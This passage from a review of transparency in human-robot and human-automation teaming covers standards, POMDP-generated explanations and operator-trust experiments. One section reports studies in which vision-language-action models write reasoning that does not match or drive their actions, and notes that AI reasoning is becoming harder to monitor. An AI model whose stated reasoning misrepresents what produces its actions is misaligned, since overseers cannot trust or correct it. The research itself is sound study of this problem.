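In the mule and planning experiments that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues review, each more detailed display included everything from the one before, so participants never saw projected outcomes without reasons. The experiments therefore couldn't test the 2014 suggestion that a hurried operator can do without level 2, or separate the effect of projected outcomes alone from their effect when combined with reasons.

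Rajabiyazdi wrote that "Transparency is a mess" in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, a set of slides on her doctoral research. She proposed grouping experiments by whether they added one, two or more than two types of information, instead of by SAT level. This avoids arguments about which SAT level an item belongs to. But it counts a statement of purpose the same as a probability of failure, so researchers can't use it to tell which kind of message helps an operator catch errors.

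### Standards and law

Standards bodies and lawmakers have had to classify the same information because manufacturers need to know what to provide. The engineering association IEEE approved IEEE 7001-2021 in December 2021 and published it in March 2022. The standard sets graded levels of transparency for autonomous systems. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which has separate scales, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

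For a robot's users, level 1 of the draft requires a manual that describes how the robot will behave in different circumstances. Level 2 requires the manual to be an interactive visualization or simulation. At level 3 the robot can answer the question "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if...?" The draft does not define level 5.

These grades don't match the SAT levels. User levels 1 and 2 can contain the same facts and differ only in how they present them. User level 3 provides reasons, as SAT's level 2 does, but only on request and after the robot has acted. Those reasons may help an operator judge the robot next time, but they come too late to stop a bad action. User level 4 covers how the robot would behave in a hypothetical situation, and a robot could meet it without predicting the outcome of its current plan. None of the defined user levels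 therefore requires the warning about sector 5.

The scale for accident investigators is different, and each level adds to the one below. At level 2, a robot logs its sensor readings, commands and movements, with the time of each. Level 3 adds its main decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them.

An assessor checks only whether each feature is present. The draft requires the information to be honest, but it doesn't require evidence that users rely on the robot more appropriately. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overreliance, citing a study in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. They don't recommend the highest level for every robot. In their invented example of a hospital vacuum cleaner, users get a manual and an interactive guide but no answers to "why" questions, because the robot has few behaviors and signals them with lights and sounds.

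European law will soon make some of this compulsory. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Point 1.1.6(g) of its mandatory health and safety requirements, in Annex III, covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must make such a machine respond to people appropriately and convey its plans in a form that operators can understand, including "what it is going to do and why".

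"What" and "why" correspond to levels 1 and 2 of SAT. The clause leaves out projected outcomes and uncertainty. It improves on the IEEE draft's "why" function in one respect, because it concerns planned actions, which an operator may still be able to stop. But it appears under the heading "Ergonomics", where the stated aim is to minimize the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress, and a reassuring message could do that without helping anyone notice a mistake. The regulation also excludes machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, and most motor vehicles, so it wouldn't cover a real version of the robotic mule or the self-driving cars in the experiments.

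The requirements may grow. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI-specific safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead.

They imagine a forklift with an AI system that should brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, but the system fails to recognize a person and the forklift doesn't brake. The driver gets no explanation, and neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record of what went wrong. The Machinery Regulation requires some autonomous machines to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, but only for national authorities that request it. Point 1.1.6(g) would hardly help the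 driver either, because a system that has detected nobody has no planned braking to communicate. The driver needs to know what the forklift has and hasn't detected, which is information that belongs to Lyons's environment model.

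## How a robot turns its decision process into a message

Standards and laws can require a robot to give its reasons, but the robot still needs a way to produce the messages. Designers can write every message by hand for a vacuum cleaner with a handful of behaviors, but a robot whose choices depend on unforeseeable sensor readings needs a program that composes messages during the mission. Wang, Pynadath and Hill built such a program for *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016). It generates messages from the same model that the robot uses to choose its actions.

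That model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical framework for making decisions under uncertainty. Suppose a robot scouts buildings in a town where gunmen may be hiding, and a human teammate then enters each building, with or without protective gear. The states are the possible situations, including facts hidden from the robot, such as whether gunmen are inside. The actions are recommending gear and declaring the building safe. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads to a particular outcome, such as an injury. Observations are the possible sensor readings, and the sensor model gives the chance of each reading in each state, including the chance that the camera shows nothing when gunmen are there. Rewards put a value on each outcome, so the program can weigh the teammate's safety against lost time.

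The process is "partially observable" because the robot receives only sensor readings, never the full state. It keeps a probability for each possible state. Together, these probabilities are its belief, which it revises after every reading. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. To decide, the program simulates each option a few steps ahead and picks the one with the highest expected reward.

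### Six messages about one building

Suppose 30% of the buildings in the town are dangerous. The camera misses the danger in 30% of those buildings and gives a false alarm in 10% of the safe ones. The robot scans a pharmacy, and the camera detects no danger.

Out of 1,000 buildings, 300 would be dangerous, and the camera would wrongly show 90 of them as clear. It would also show 630 of the 700 safe buildings as clear. So 90 of the 720 clear readings would come from dangerous buildings:

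P(danger | clear) = (0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.09 / 0.72 = 0.125

The robot should therefore report that it is 87.5% confident that the pharmacy is safe.

Whether the teammate should wear gear depends on the time that could be lost with or without it, as well as on the 0.125 probability that the pharmacy is dangerous. Suppose that gear takes one minute to put on and take off, and that anyone who enters a dangerous building without it suffers an injury that delays the team by ten minutes. Going in without gear then delays the team by 0.125 × 10 = 1.25 minutes on average, so the robot should recommend gear even though the pharmacy is probably safe. An operator who saw only the recommendation might think the robot had detected a danger.

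Wang and colleagues wrote a type of sentence for each part of the POMDP. For the pharmacy, the six types might read as follows.

| Part of the POMDP | What the message conveys | Invented message |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Decision | "Wear protective gear in the pharmacy." |
| States | Confidence | "The pharmacy is safe, with 87.5% confidence." |
| Transition probabilities | Likely outcome | "Without gear, the chance of injury is 12.5%." |
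| Observations | Sensor reading | "The camera has detected no gunmen." |
| Sensor model | Sensor limits | "The camera misses gunmen 30% of the time." |
| Rewards | Expected benefit | "Gear costs a minute but avoids a possible ten-minute delay." |

Designers write the sentences beforehand and leave gaps for the program to fill. For the confidence message, the program inserts the number from the current belief. For the likely outcome, it multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of injury in that state and adds up the results. For the expected benefit, it calculates the effects on safety and on time separately, then picks a favorable or unfavorable sentence for each. The designers must supply the words for each action and reading, but the same method works for any robot that uses a POMDP.

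In SAT terms, the decision belongs to level 1, the sensor reading to level 2, and the likely outcome to level 3. Each message has its own source in the model, so an experimenter can add one without the others. This wasn't possible with the SAT displays, which were cumulative.

### When the robot's model of itself is wrong

A faithful explanation reports what produced the machine's behavior. The messages about the pharmacy are faithful because the program used the numbers in them to reach its recommendation. They are also accurate, but only because the sensor model happens to be right.

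Suppose the camera still misses 30% of dangers, but the sensor model uses a figure of 5%, perhaps because the designers tested the camera in good light. After a clear reading, the robot now calculates the chance of danger as 0.015 / 0.645, or about 2.3%, and reports that it is about 98% confident the building is safe. It also stops recommending gear, because it calculates that going in without gear would lose only 0.23 minutes on average. By the robot's figures, about 17 of the 720 clear readings would come from dangerous buildings, but the actual number is still 90.

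The robot badly misleads the operator even though it reports exactly what it calculated. More transparency of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the likely outcome it reported would also be wrong, and its message about the sensor's limits would include the same faulty 5% figure. Only the sensor reading, "The camera has detected no gunmen," would still be true, because it doesn't depend on the sensor model. An operator who had seen the camera miss people could discount that reading. This is a good reason to show some raw evidence alongside a confidence figure, at least to operators who know the equipment.

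### What the messages did for people

The same researchers compared three kinds of message in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*. They recruited 160 people online and analyzed data from 140. Each participant carried out three missions with a simulated robot and searched eight buildings per mission. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without gear died in the simulation, and the team had to search the whole town again. Putting on the gear took about 30 seconds, as did taking it off.

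Half of the robot's versions were always right. The others had a faulty camera and sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Some participants saw only the robot's decision, some also saw its confidence, and some saw the decision with readings from the chemical sensor, camera and microphone. Each participant worked with only one version.

With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation made a large difference.

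| Message from the faulty robot | Trust (1–7) | Reported understanding (1–7) | Correct decisions | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 4.31 | 3.66 | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| Decision and confidence | 6.15 | 5.51 | 91.9% | 84.6% |
| Decision and sensor readings | 6.07 | 5.71 | 87.0% | 81.5% |

The gains in trust, understanding and correct decisions were statistically significant, but the rise in compliance (the share of recommendations followed) was not. The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly.

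These averages mix right and wrong recommendations, but a rough separation is possible. Accepting a wrong recommendation counts towards compliance but not towards correct decisions, and rejecting one does the reverse. If the robot is wrong in a share e of cases, and participants accept a share F of its wrong recommendations, then:

compliance − correct decisions = e(2F − 1)

Wang and colleagues put the robot's error rate at 16.7%. If that rate held in every group, participants who saw only the decision accepted about 57% of the wrong recommendations and 78% of the right ones. With confidence messages, they accepted about 28% of the wrong ones and 96% of the right ones, and with sensor readings, about 34% and 91%. These estimates are crude, partly because teams that had to restart met some buildings more than once. They still suggest that the explanations made participants much better at telling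 right recommendations from wrong ones (sensitivity, or d′), beyond any effect on how often they agreed.

The confidence messages could do this because they varied with the robot's accuracy. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might still pick up a hostile conversation, and the conflict lowered the robot's confidence in its mistaken report of "safe". A participant could learn to distrust any report with confidence below, say, 75%. A robot with a single sensor and a wrong model of it, like the one at the pharmacy, would give no such clue.

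The first version of the sensor message gave readings from the chemical sensor and the camera but not from a microphone. With the faulty robot, participants who saw this version made correct decisions 74.0% of the time, hardly better than those who saw only the robot's decision, and trusted the robot no more. They might suspect that the camera was missing people, but they had no way to tell when. Adding the microphone readings gave them a second source of evidence. The two versions are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers tested the two-sensor version first and it included advice about gear that they later dropped. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations*, which reports the two-sensor version, shares many of its group averages with the three-message experiment, so the two papers aren't independent tests. It also reports that all the participants excluded for incomplete data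 came from groups that received explanations. If they were the people who struggled most with the longer messages, excluding them would make the results look better than they should.

When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference to any measure. Participants followed 93.4% of its decisions when it gave no explanation and 87.8% when it also stated its confidence. That drop could be chance, but designers should look for drops like it, because an operator who sees "78% confident" may reject good advice.

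The trust scores are harder to interpret. When the robot gave only its decisions, participants rated their trust at 4.31 for the faulty robot and 6.39 for the perfect one, reflecting a real difference in ability. With confidence messages, the scores were 6.15 and 6.18. This looks like worse calibration, because participants trusted a robot that was wrong one time in six about as much as one that was never wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that the faulty robot had become more useful, since its messages helped people work out when to ignore it. That is plausible, and the improvement in decisions supports it, but the trust scores alone couldn't rule out overtrust.

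### Feeling informed and being informed

Participants who received confidence figures also felt they understood how the robot made decisions. This worried Wang and colleagues, because people can't tell from a percentage how the robot arrived at it. The researchers measured understanding only by asking participants to rate statements such as "I understand the robot's decision-making process".

In a 2018 follow-up, *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues recruited 61 students at a US military academy. Each student carried out eight missions with eight versions of a simulated robot and searched 15 buildings per mission. The robot was wrong about three of the 15, and half of the versions reported their confidence. The study added a test after each mission, in which the students had to name the parts of the robot that needed repair.

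Students who saw confidence messages rated their own understanding higher than students who didn't (3.65 versus 2.75 out of 7), but their average score on the repair question was lower (0.275 versus 0.414 out of 1). The researchers suggest that students without the messages had to work out what was wrong with the robot, while the others could follow the percentages without thinking about where they came from. This trade-off may be acceptable for someone deciding whether to enter a building, but not for a technician or an operator who has to carry on after the confidence figures fail.

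The students' decisions also improved, though somewhat less than those of the online participants who saw the faulty robot's confidence. Compliance fell from 89.3% to 78.9%, and correct decisions rose from 69% to 85.1%. The same arithmetic as before suggests that students without confidence figures accepted nearly every wrong recommendation, while those with the figures accepted about a third. It also suggests that students accepted right recommendations slightly more often with the figures, about 90% of the time compared with 86%. Trust ratings on the questionnaire rose from 2.99 to 5.07 even though students relied on the robot less.

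Two other features of the robot had much less effect. In some versions, it admitted each error and promised to update its algorithms after the mission. This had no significant overall effect on trust or decisions, although the students never worked with the same version again and so couldn't see whether it kept the promise. Other versions looked like a dog, and students trusted these less than a wheeled robot after the first mission (3.58 versus 4.39 out of 7), but the difference faded from the second mission on.

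Wang and colleagues also suggested partly correcting for a wrong sensor model by including the possibility of sensor failure in the POMDP. The robot would then lower its confidence in the camera each time its teammate found someone the camera had missed. This would require the robot to learn of its mistakes, which was possible here because the teammate entered every building.

### Robots that write out their reasoning

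A POMDP has labeled parts, so a program can look up a belief or an error rate and put it into a sentence. Many newer robots have nothing comparable to look up. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a natural-language instruction into movements. Some of these models write out a plan or a chain of reasoning before they act, and this text seems to be what an operator needs.

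But a robot's actions can differ from what it writes. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot told to put alphabet soup and butter in a basket. It correctly wrote that it needed to pick up the soup, but then grasped the cream cheese.

Researchers have looked for such failures in two ways. The simpler way is to compare the text with the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) used another AI model to check whether a driving model's description of the scene matched the camera image, whether each step of its reasoning followed from the one before, and whether its planned path matched the stated reasons. The base model passed every check on 27.7% of its outputs. Further training that rewarded consistency raised this to 61.4%, while a version trained only for accurate paths reached 43.4%. When the researchers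 edited a cyclist into the road, the version trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found an even weaker match in DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. When its text stated an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved the right way in the next short burst of movement 9.0% of the time and the wrong way 14.9% of the time. In the other 76.1% of cases, it moved by no more than two millimeters. Some of those intentions may have applied to later movements, since an arm has to reach an object before it can grasp it, but that doesn't explain why the gripper moved the wrong way more often than the right way.

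Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the text had produced the action. The same camera image might lead the network to write "slow down" and, separately, to brake. To find out, researchers have to change the text, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes. Karnik and colleagues did this with the robot arm across 100 attempts at its tasks. It succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning at all. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The text did alter some of the arm's movements, but not in the direction its meaning implied.

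*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's text can match its driving even when the text's meaning doesn't affect the driving. Of the driving models tested in a simulator, ORION produced text that matched its driving most closely. The researchers then took reasoning that had accompanied ORION's braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. The model planned to travel less far in 81.9% of steps, as it should if it were following the text. But the figure was 81.4% when they shuffled the words into nonsense and 90.4% when they replaced the text with repetitions of the word "depicts", so the inserted text changed ORION's driving whether or not it made sense.

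This result also shows a weakness in a simpler measure. *Fast ECoT* (2025) estimates faithfulness by cutting a robot's reasoning short at each step and measuring how much its action changes. A large change shows that the action depends on the missing text, but ORION would also respond strongly to meaningless text.

Another driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, did respond to meaning. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car that wasn't there, it braked, and after about six seconds it had traveled 20 meters less than it otherwise would have. An instruction to accelerate had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Karnik and colleagues used this responsiveness by having a second model steer Alpamayo's reasoning away from likely errors, which lowered its collision rate in the 300 hardest simulated scenes from 15.3% to 10.7%. The same method raised the accuracy of the robot arm's statements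 about what it was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, but it didn't improve the arm's success at tasks.

Other tests are less favorable to driving models. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) changed the meaning of the reasoning in four models, including Alpamayo 1.5, and found that the planned paths moved much less than when the cameras were blanked out. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing written reasoning hardly affected planning scores, while removing information about the car's motion and route lowered them sharply. In *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), models that correctly answered more questions about the causes of a car's behavior were no better at planning a path when those causes changed.

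The results for Alpamayo 1.5 may conflict less than they seem to. Blanking out the cameras is a drastic change, so a real effect of the text could look small in comparison. Nguyen and colleagues also used empty roads, where the cameras showed little that could outweigh the text, and a simulator that looked unlike the real footage the model was trained on. They regard their effect sizes as an upper limit. The text probably influences Alpamayo most when the cameras show little, so it probably doesn't fully explain why the car acts as it does.

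An operator can't tell any of this from the text, because it reads equally well whether or not it affects the action. Even a model that follows its text may not write down everything that matters. Frontier AI models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

An operator who only wants to know what the robot will do next needs its text to match its actions, and designers can enforce that. Wu and colleagues had their model propose several sequences of movements, simulated the result of each, and used a second model to pick the one that best fitted the written plan. On tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, this performed up to 15% better than earlier methods. But an operator who wants to correct the robot's stated reasons needs those reasons to affect what it does.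 DeepThinkVLA at one point wrote that it was holding the cream cheese when its gripper was empty. Karnik and colleagues corrected the sentence, but the arm kept moving much as before.

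## Showing reasons and predicted outcomes

Even a faithful explanation is of little use unless it helps the operator respond better to the machine's advice. Most researchers who have tested this used a similar task, with simulated vehicles and no physical robot. The operator receives a mission and chooses between two plans for carrying it out with uncrewed vehicles. A decision aid, which is sometimes wrong, recommends one of the plans. Experimenters test what changes when the display also shows the aid's reasons or forecasts.

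In the version that University of Western Australia researchers use, each mission offers two vehicles, which may fly, drive or sail. The vehicles differ in arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them. Percentages show how much each factor matters for the mission. Map symbols mark conditions such as storms or traffic, which count only if they lie on a vehicle's route.

Suppose an operator is choosing between two vehicles, and arrival time counts for 80% of the decision. Vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 24, but a thunderstorm on vehicle 1's route will add 10 minutes, so vehicle 2 is the better choice. A decision aid that leaves out the storm will recommend vehicle 1. If the display gives only the aid's final scores, the operator sees 20 minutes against 24 and has to redo the calculation to find the mistake. A fuller display adds a symbol for each condition the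 aid has included above the score. The operator can then see that the storm is missing, but only by comparing the display with the map.

### Adding reasons and forecasts step by step

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), college students used three displays in turn, for eight missions each. The basic display showed only the plan recommended by an automated aid. The second added the reasons for the plan, such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities. The third also listed uncertainties, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed. The aid's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of the commander's intentions or new intelligence, which the students received in separate messages.

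Bhaskara, in the Australian defence review, gives the rates for the two fuller displays and their gains over the basic one. The other figures can be calculated from these.

| Display | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 55% | about 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | about 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | about 86% |

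A student who accepted every plan would have been right 62.5% of the time. Reasons helped students accept good plans and reject bad ones, while the uncertainty statements mostly helped them reject bad ones. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these averages, rises from about 0.8 to 1.6 and then 2.1, with little change in response bias (c). Students did not take longer to decide or report more workload. They trusted the aid's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the basic one.

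This is about as good a result as the SAT model's designers could have hoped for, but the task made the aid's errors easier to catch. Everything on the display was true, and the aid went wrong by leaving something out. A student could therefore catch the error by comparing the reasons with a message she had already read, without having to find a false number among them.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about predicted outcomes than its "level 3" label suggests, because the fullest display mainly added uncertainty. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with a changed interface in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, and people again performed best with the fuller displays. Workload did not rise significantly, but decisions took longer. Accounts of the displays differ. Stowers and colleagues describe a basic display, one with reasons, and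 one with reasons and uncertainty. According to the earlier summary in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, all three displays included reasons, with projections added in the second and uncertainty in the third. This makes it hard to tell what the forecasts contributed.

Two other experiments that Bhaskara reviews better isolate the effect of forecasts, though participants in them did not accept or reject advice. In the robotic mule study, researchers paused the simulation and asked participants about the robot. When the display showed projected outcomes as well as reasons, participants understood the robot's reasoning better and predicted its next state more accurately. Adding uncertainty to the display brought no further gain. In Wright and colleagues' experiment, however, a forecast did not improve decisions. Participants chose routes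 for a squad with a robot, and those who saw a graph of each route's effect on total supplies used more fuel than those who saw only the reasons.

Wright and colleagues also studied RoboLeader, the convoy program, and found that adding more detail removed the benefit of giving reasons. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the program gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and they rejected no more of the right ones. When the message also gave the age of the fog report, wrong acceptances rose again and were not significantly different from those with no reason. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret, since the fog may have cleared or thickened. Participants who saw the reason alone made the fewest wrong acceptances but reported the lowest trust, so a designer who relied on the trust questionnaire would have picked a worse display.

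In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants received information about both routes instead of only their current one, as in the first. Showing them reasons no longer reduced complacent behavior overall. Participants who had scored as prone to complacency performed worse than the others when they saw reasons, but not when they didn't. Reasons may help most when they contain information the operator couldn't otherwise find.

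### Airline pilots and diversion advice

College students may treat a simulated vehicle more casually than professionals would treat an aircraft. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 12 airline pilots, 11 of whom had more than 10,000 flying hours. The team, which included Lyons, came from NASA, the US Air Force and a private company. NASA was exploring how a person on the ground could support airliners with smaller crews, and it had built a program that recommends where to land when an aircraft can't reach its destination.

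Each pilot diverted six aircraft in each of six scenarios, under time pressure. The basic display gave the recommended airport and runway. The second added the chance of landing on the first attempt, such as 55%, and the third also explained how the route, approach and landing affected that figure. The displays therefore added the predicted outcome before the reasons, the reverse of the order in the SAT experiments, so the study comes close to testing the suggestion by Chen and colleagues that a hurried operator may need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome.

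Trust rose with each addition. Checking fell. With the basic display, pilots looked up the weather broadcasts or approach charts behind 62% to 65% of recommendations. With the percentage, or the percentage and its explanation, they did so for 28% to 34% of low-risk recommendations and 41% to 44% of high-risk ones. Pilots also asked about alternative airports less often when the risk was low:

| Display | Looked at alternatives, low risk | Looked at alternatives, high risk |
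|---|---|---|
| Airport only | 74% | 73% |
| Airport and chance of success | 38% | 76% |
| Airport, chance of success and reasons | 37% | 78% |

The percentage accounts for nearly all of this change, and the reasons added almost nothing. Pilots seem to have used the figure sensibly. They saved effort when the program gave a high chance of success and kept looking when it gave a low one.

Sadler and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the display on pilots' agreement with the program, which ranged from 73% to 95% across the conditions. Their test therefore doesn't support the statement in their summary that pilots agreed more as transparency increased. But with only 12 pilots, who mostly agreed anyway, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

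A larger difficulty is that the program never gave bad advice. It always recommended the airport it calculated to be the safest available, so pilots lost nothing by skipping the weather broadcast. If some recommendations had been based on an old weather report, the same drop in checking might have sent aircraft into a storm. The experiment shows that professionals check less when they see a probability, but it can't show whether they check too little.

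### More good advice accepted, but no more bad advice rejected

The Western Australian experiments include bad advice, and in most of them the error appears in the displayed reasons. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people, mostly students, 120 missions each. Half used an aid that was 65% reliable, and the other half used one that was 90% reliable. Two displays gave the aid's final scores, but only the fuller one also showed how the aid had reached them, including the symbols for the conditions it had counted.

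The fuller display raised the hit rate from 88% to 94%. The gain came mainly with the less reliable aid, which people otherwise tended to underuse. They also decided faster, in 13.5 seconds instead of 18, and reported less workload. Trust ratings and the rejection of wrong advice did not depend on the display. With the 90% reliable aid, people rejected 67% of wrong recommendations with the sparser display and 65% with the fuller one.

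"Hit rate" is defined more strictly here than usual. A participant scored a hit only by accepting the right plan and also saying correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. Sometimes the aid made a small error that didn't change the best choice, and a participant who accepted its plan without noticing the error didn't score a hit. Part of the rise from 88% to 94% may therefore come from participants noticing more of these harmless errors rather than accepting more good advice.

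A modest improvement in how often people rejected bad advice could also have gone undetected. The 90% reliable aid had inaccurate information on at most 12 of the 120 missions, so each person had few chances to reject bad advice. Among people with the fuller display, those using the more reliable aid rejected less bad advice than those using the less reliable one (65% against 76%). Gegoff and colleagues had hoped that showing the calculation would prevent this difference.

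Other work from the same laboratory, including *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, reports similar results. In 2023 Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft gave some participants a second task to do alongside the vehicle missions. Fuller reasons helped people use the aid more accurately when they had only the missions to do. With the second task, fuller reasons led to faster decisions, higher trust and a stronger tendency to agree with the aid.

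Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 12 or 25 seconds to decide in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, and people caught fewer of the automated aid's errors with the shorter limit. Many operators of real vehicles would be both busy and short of time.

Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues tested fuller displays in 2021 with people managing several uncrewed vehicles, and found that more transparency could lower the rate at which they correctly rejected bad advice. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, treat this as part of a wider pattern. Transparency usually makes people's use of an aid more accurate overall, but it can also bias them towards agreeing with the aid, and then correct rejections stay level or fall. Overall accuracy does not always improve, however. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which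 is mainly about letting operators choose what to see, a fuller fixed display made decisions quicker but not more accurate.

### The same information without a recommendation

In all of these experiments, the reasons came with a recommendation. An operator who sees "send vehicle 1" first may read the scores only to confirm it, so some researchers have suggested omitting the recommendation so that she has to use the information herself. Gegoff and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiment with 142 students.

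The students fell into three groups. The first saw only the map, the vehicles' capabilities and the percentages. The second also saw the system's final score for each capability, and the third saw how the system had calculated each score. Every student completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without one. The recommendation was wrong in 17.5% of missions, and in another 17.5% the information contained an error that didn't change the best choice. After each mission, students who had seen the extra information said whether it was accurate, and everyone learned whether they had chosen correctly.

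Students chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with a recommendation and 85% without one. They took 16.1 seconds to decide with a recommendation and 17.4 without. Always following the recommendation would have been correct 82.5% of the time. Among students who had a recommendation, those who also had extra information chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with roughly 86% for those who didn't. The extra information made no significant difference for students without a recommendation.

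The experiment counts against Gegoff and colleagues' original prediction that the information would help more when students had to decide for themselves. It doesn't establish that information helps only alongside a recommendation, though they lean toward that conclusion. A significant effect with a recommendation and a non-significant one without it don't show that the two effects differ, and the interaction, which tests that difference directly, was not significant.

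Some evidence suggests that a recommendation makes people read less carefully. Students correctly judged whether the information was accurate in 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one, a small but statistically significant difference. Students without a recommendation also reported more workload when they had extra information than when they had none, as they would if they were working through it. With a recommendation, the extra information made no significant difference to workload.

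The amount of information mattered less than how the display presented it. Students who saw the full calculation decided faster than those who saw only the final scores (15.7 seconds against 19.9), reported a lower workload, and trusted the system more (2.57 out of 5 against 2.14). Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to the simple symbols, which meant students didn't have to work out what lay behind each score. Students with no extra information were still the fastest, at 14.2 seconds.

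These students had good reason to keep checking, because they had to judge the information after every mission and immediately found out whether they were right. Operators at work often aren't asked for such a judgment or told whether it was right, so a recommendation might reduce their checking by much more than one mission in a hundred. When these students had a recommendation, extra information again increased both their sensitivity and their bias towards agreeing.

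### Understanding, persuasion or less checking

There are three possible explanations for why reasons help people accept good advice but don't help them reject bad advice. The operator may understand the advice better, though it is then puzzling that she doesn't catch more errors. She may simply find advice more convincing when it comes with details. Or she may take the presence of reasons as a sign that she no longer needs to check the advice.

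Persuasion alone doesn't explain the results well. Suppose people accept 88% of good advice and reject 70% of bad advice, and a new display makes every recommendation more convincing by the same amount. If they now accept 94% of good advice, signal detection theory predicts that they will reject only about 56% of bad advice. Gegoff and colleagues found no drop nearly that large in their 2023 experiment, though the comparison is rough because they defined a hit strictly. Persuasion also can't explain why the students in Mercado and colleagues' experiment rejected more bad advice when they saw reasons.

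But persuasion could explain some results that look like better understanding. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) told participants in a simulated ship-collision task which features of the situation the aid used. Participants followed the aid more and performed better, but because the aid was usually right, agreeing with it more often could have improved their performance even if they understood it no better.

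Operators may also understand the aid's correct advice better than its mistakes. When the aid is right, the operator can follow the displayed calculation and confirm it. When the aid has missed a storm, the calculation looks just as complete, and the only clue to the error is a missing symbol. People are likely to find it easier to confirm what is on the screen than to notice what isn't. Showing reasons would then make good advice easier to recognize but do little to expose bad advice. This matches the pattern in the data, and it could happen without operators becoming more gullible.

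An operator who notices the error still has to work out whether it changes the best choice. In the opening example, a storm that added three minutes would leave vehicle 1 ahead, at 23 minutes against 24, but one that added five would put it behind. A correct rejection rate doesn't distinguish people who missed an error from people who saw it and accepted the bad advice anyway. Researchers could separate the two groups using the Western Australian task, which records both the plan a person chooses and whether she called the information accurate. The first group needs a display that makes errors more visible, and the second needs help working out how an error affects the choice.

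The evidence for reduced checking is the most direct, but it is hard to interpret. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* describes a version of the vehicle task in which people could pay a small amount to check the aid with a calculator. With more transparency, they used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. The pilots who stopped looking up the weather behaved similarly. But a display that shows the calculations may replace the calculator, and a person who reads it carefully has still checked the aid. Faster decisions are hard to interpret for the same reason.

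*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* reports that a more transparent display made participants' use of an automated aid more accurate, but a reminder to pay attention did not. When participants' trust was poorly calibrated, they received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. Perhaps they ignored it, or perhaps inattention was not the whole problem and they were already looking at the right things but failing to see what was wrong. Fuller information also helps people with good control of their attention more than it helps others, which suggests that operators have to make some effort to benefit from it.

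Measures that could separate the three explanations already exist, but few experiments have used them.

| Explanation | What to vary or record | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Better understanding | Errors that the display exposes and errors that it can't | Operators reject more bad advice only when the display exposes the error |
| Persuasion | Reasons that are true but have no bearing on the choice | Operators accept more advice, good and bad, even with irrelevant reasons |
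| Less checking | Eye movements, or information that stays covered until the operator uncovers it | Operators look at less of the original evidence and miss errors they catch when made to look |

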